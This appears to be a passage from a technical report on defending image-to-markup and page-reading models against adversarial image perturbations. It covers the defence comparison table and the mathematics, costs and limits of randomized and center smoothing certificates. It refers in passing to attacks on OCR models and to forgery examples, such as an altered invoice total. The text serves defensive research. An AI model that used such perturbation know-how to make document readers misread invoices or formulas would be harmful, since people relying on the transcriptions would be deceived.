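| Adversarial training of encoder and language model | Several times the training compute and some clean accuracy | Small perturbations, both targeted and untargeted | Good for captions and short answers; no test found on page transcription |
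| Fine-tuning the encoder alone (FARE) | Moderate training; over a quarter of clean TextVQA accuracy | The same, but fails more often under strong attacks | Good for captions and short answers, with modest benefits |
| Fixed resizing, JPEG or blur | Little compute; loss of fine detail | Perturbations made without allowing for the processing | Weak: the attack on MinerU2.5 survived its resizing |
| Random noise | Little compute; unknown loss on small print | Attacks by people who don't know the full pipeline | Moderate for captions and short answers; gains do not extend to fully informed attackers |
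| Render and compare | Rendering each output; false alarms on scans and watermarked pages | Visible substitutions, missing text and loops | Indirect: researchers have used it to score clean outputs |
| A second, unrelated reader | About twice the running cost, plus human review | Errors that only one model makes | Indirect: low transfer between model families that answer questions about documents |

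## Can the robustness of a structured output be proved?

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work, so a failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the output by more than a stated amount. It also covers attacks within that size that nobody has invented yet.

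No one seems to have published a robustness certificate for image-to-markup models, although the theory for one exists. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) proves a bound on how much the output can change for any type of output that has a suitable distance measure, as strings do. However, the bound covers only very small changes to a page.

### Voting over noisy copies

Some methods examine the network itself and determine exactly whether a harmful perturbation exists. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, these methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and page readers are far larger. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. For a classifier f, the smoothed classifier is

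g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c )

where η adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The guarantee applies to g, while f remains as easy to fool as before.

The proof rests on a fact about normal distributions. Take any set of images, such as all those that f labels "minus", and suppose that a share p of the noisy copies of x fall in it. If an attacker moves x by at most ε in the l2 norm, the share in the set is still at least

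p_ε = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. In the worst case, the set has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. With p = 0.9, that boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from x. If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.25 brings x one standard deviation closer, which leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 0.61. A set that holds 90% of the noisy copies therefore still holds at least 61% after any shift of 0.25, whatever the network looks like.

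Since 61% is still a majority, the smoothed classifier still outputs "minus". Its output cannot change until the shift reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), or about 0.32, where the share could fall to one half.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the photographs, and on 49% it was both right and certified at a radius of 0.5. To certify a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, and the classifier was then right on 44% of the photographs and both right and certified at that radius on 12%. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds.

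### Replacing the vote with a ball

Voting doesn't work for a full page, because nearly every noisy copy may give a slightly different string, so no string would win a majority. Kumar and Goldstein use distance instead. They define a ball as all the outputs within some distance r of a central output. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy copies' outputs.

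To see why this output is stable, let x′ be any attacked image within ε of x, and let c and c′ be the smoothed outputs for x and x′. Suppose that a ball of radius r around c holds more than half of the noisy outputs of x′. Then:

1. The smallest ball around c′ holds at least half of the noisy outputs of x′. Its radius r′ is at most r, because the ball around c already holds more than half and the model chose the smallest ball that would do.
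2. Together, the two balls hold more than 100% of the same distribution, so they must overlap. Call an output in the overlap y.
3. By the triangle inequality, d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ r + r′ ≤ 2r.

The Gaussian bound lets the developer find r without trying every x′. If a ball holds more than Φ(ε/σ) of the clean image's noisy outputs, it must hold more than half of the noisy outputs after the image is shifted by ε in any direction. With ε = σ, this share is 84%. The developer therefore measures the radius around c that contains 84% of the clean image's noisy outputs, and no attack of size ε can move the smoothed output by more than twice that radius.

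### Allowing for sampling error

In practice, the developer has only a sample of noisy outputs, so Kumar and Goldstein's procedure has safety margins:

1. Run the model on 10,000 noisy copies and choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others. Its ball may be up to twice as wide as the best one, which raises the bound from 2r to 3r.
2. Run it on 10,000 fresh copies to check the ball. With their settings, the procedure abstains if fewer than about 47% of the new outputs fall inside.
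3. Run it on a million more copies, and take r as the distance that covers a share q of the outputs.

They require every ball to keep 55% of the outputs after the shift instead of just over half. For ε = σ, this raises the required share from 84% to 87.0%, and allowing for sampling error in the last step raises q to 87.1%. The resulting bound of 3r holds with 99% probability.

Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a formula image give exactly `\frac{a-b}{2}`. A ball of radius zero then holds enough outputs, so the bound is zero and no shift of 0.25 can change the smoothed output. If only 80% give this string and another 10% are one edit away, the radius r is 1 and the bound is three edits. A single edit can turn the minus into a plus, so a nonzero bound on a formula gives little protection against forgery.

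For an invoice, the developer could use a distance that is 0 if two transcriptions give the same total and 1 if they don't. To certify the total, 87.1% of the noisy readings would have to agree on it, but they could differ on the rest of the page.

The method tolerates a few disastrous readings. If 5% of the noisy copies send the decoder into a loop, those outputs lie far outside the ball and hardly affect its centre. But if more than about 13% do, r may reach thousands of edits, and the certificate, though still correct, would rule out almost no outputs.

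Kumar and Goldstein mention language and image-to-text systems as possible uses, but they tested the method on a face detector and on models that output images. For the face detector, they bounded how far an attack could move the box around a face. When the attack shifted the input by up to 0.5, the method guaranteed that the attacked box would overlap the clean one by at least 80% for the typical test image.

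### Which distances work

The proof needs the triangle inequality, and several common measures for markup don't satisfy it. Levenshtein distance satisfies it, because editing a into b and then b into c is one way of editing a into c. The matching-block ratio ρ that guided the string-only attack on DeepSeek-OCR and the normalised edit distance that many benchmarks report don't.

| Distance | Strings | First to second | Second to third | First to third | Inequality holds |
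|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | a, ab, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 − ρ | a, ab, b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | no |
| Levenshtein divided by the longer length | ab, aba, ba | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | no |

The proof requires that if two balls of radius 1/3 overlap, their centres are at most 2/3 apart. This is not true under 1 − ρ, because the balls around "a" and "b" both contain "ab", yet the distance between "a" and "b" is 1. One minus TEDS also violates the triangle inequality, for example on three tables that differ only in one cell, which contains "ab", "aba" or "ba".

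Kumar and Goldstein show that a weaker inequality, d(a, c) ≤ γ · ( d(a, b) + d(b, c) ), is enough if γ is a known constant, though the certified bound grows. For 1 − ρ, the strings "a", "ab" and "b" require γ to be at least 1.5, and longer strings might require more. It is simpler to certify the Levenshtein distance and divide the bound by the length of the clean smoothed output, which limits the character error rate relative to that output.

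The distance may also be zero for two different strings. A developer could therefore compile both strings and measure the l2 distance between the pictures, so that `{a-b \over 2}` and `\frac{a-b}{2}` count as the same output. Outputs that don't compile would need a fixed picture, such as an error page.

### How little a radius of 0.25 covers

A colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,145,728 values. If an attacker changes each by 8/255, the l2 norm of the perturbation is

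(8/255) · √3,145,728 ≈ 56

which is over 200 times the radius of 0.25. Spread evenly over the page, a shift of 0.25 would change each value by less than 0.04 of a grey level, which an ordinary image file can't even store.

More noise would increase the radius, but not nearly enough. With a million samples and the same margins, center smoothing can't certify a shift of more than about 2.8σ. A radius of 56 would need a σ of about 20, which is twenty times the range from black to white. A sharper proof wouldn't help, because Cohen and colleagues show that their l2 radius is the best possible given only how often the classifier gives each label under this noise.

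Higher resolution doesn't close the gap either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise because a reader can average neighbouring pixels. Doubling the height and width allows roughly twice the noise, and therefore twice the radius, but it also doubles the l2 norm of an attack that changes every pixel by 8 levels.

The radius is more useful against attacks that change only a few pixels. In the attack on pix2tex by Yoshida and colleagues, the reported PSNR values correspond to average l2 norms of about 0.18 to 0.24 if the images were greyscale and 50 by 400 pixels. Many of those perturbations would fall just inside a radius of 0.25. A certificate would be possible only if pix2tex still transcribed the formulas consistently under the smoothing noise.

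That is a demanding condition, because σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, the strength Sun and colleagues chose for a test meant to show complete reading failure. Small print would probably suffer most. If a decimal point is a single pixel, darker than the paper by a quarter of the brightness range, the noise will make about 16% of the blank pixels around it look at least as dark. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images to limit the loss of accuracy, and a page reader would need similar training.

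The procedure with a million samples needs 1.02 million transcriptions per page, which would cost about $100 at van Strien's figure of up to $0.10 per 1,000 pages. Kumar and Goldstein used 20,000 runs in all for the face detector. That many transcriptions would cost about $2 per page but raise q only to 88.6%.

Comparing the outputs also takes time. Finding the centre of 10,000 transcriptions requires about 50 million Levenshtein distances, each between strings of perhaps 4,000 characters. Kumar and Goldstein's version for large outputs tries only about 30 candidate centres, which cuts the number of distances to 300,000 and still gives a bound of 3r.

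### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, shows that certificates for large outputs can be computed quickly. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a smoothing method that votes on each pixel separately and abstains where no label wins clearly enough. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, instead build a network whose output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. On street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, they certified 81.8% of pixels as correct at an l2 radius of 0.1, in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing certified 83.1% but took about a minute per image.

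This design doesn't transfer easily to page readers, because most current ones rely on attention. Massena and colleagues left out networks with attention because standard attention layers have no such fixed multiple. Their largest radius in this comparison was 0.17, also hundreds of times too small to cover an attack that changes every pixel by 8 levels.

For text, one could try to certify each token as if it were a label. *CertMoE* (2026), which certifies language models that classify text, suggests that this could work in principle. The obstacle, as *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains for attacks on training data, is that a token's certificate assumes that all earlier tokens stay the same. A proof that the fourth token of `\frac{a-b}{2}` remains a minus is useless if the attack changes the first token to `a`.

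If every token, including the end token, has a certificate, then within the smallest certified radius no prefix can change and the whole string is safe. But one uncertified token leaves everything after it unprotected. The chances of sampling error also add up across tokens. To keep the total below 1% on a 2,000-token page, each certificate can have at most a 0.0005% chance of failing.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to group answers that mean the same thing, then counts the votes for each group. For formulas, a LaTeX compiler could do the grouping more reliably, by putting together strings that render the same picture. However, the experiments certified only whether LLaVA's replies to dangerous requests were harmful or harmless. That kind of certificate would not rule out an invoice total of 7,250.00 in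 place of the correct 1,250.00, because both answers are harmless.

They also found that using 100 noisy copies instead of 1,000 gave about 60% of the radius and cut the time from 38 seconds to 2.8 on four data-centre graphics processors. A page of markup would take more time because it is usually much longer than a chat reply.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, cover attackers who change both an image and its accompanying text. They prove that one can't simply combine separate certificates for the two, but their own certificate again concerns a safe-or-unsafe decision. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certification as most natural for individual components, such as image encoders, and end-to-end certification of token-by-token generation as still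 challenging.

The closest certificate to one for markup is *STR-Cert* (2024). It guarantees that a scene-text recogniser, which reads text in photographs, will output the same entire character sequence when every pixel varies within its own range. The guarantee therefore applies directly to l-infinity budgets and avoids the conversion that makes l2 certificates so weak on large pages. However, it covers only plain characters, and a certificate for a page reader would have to guarantee that thousands of markup tokens stay unchanged.
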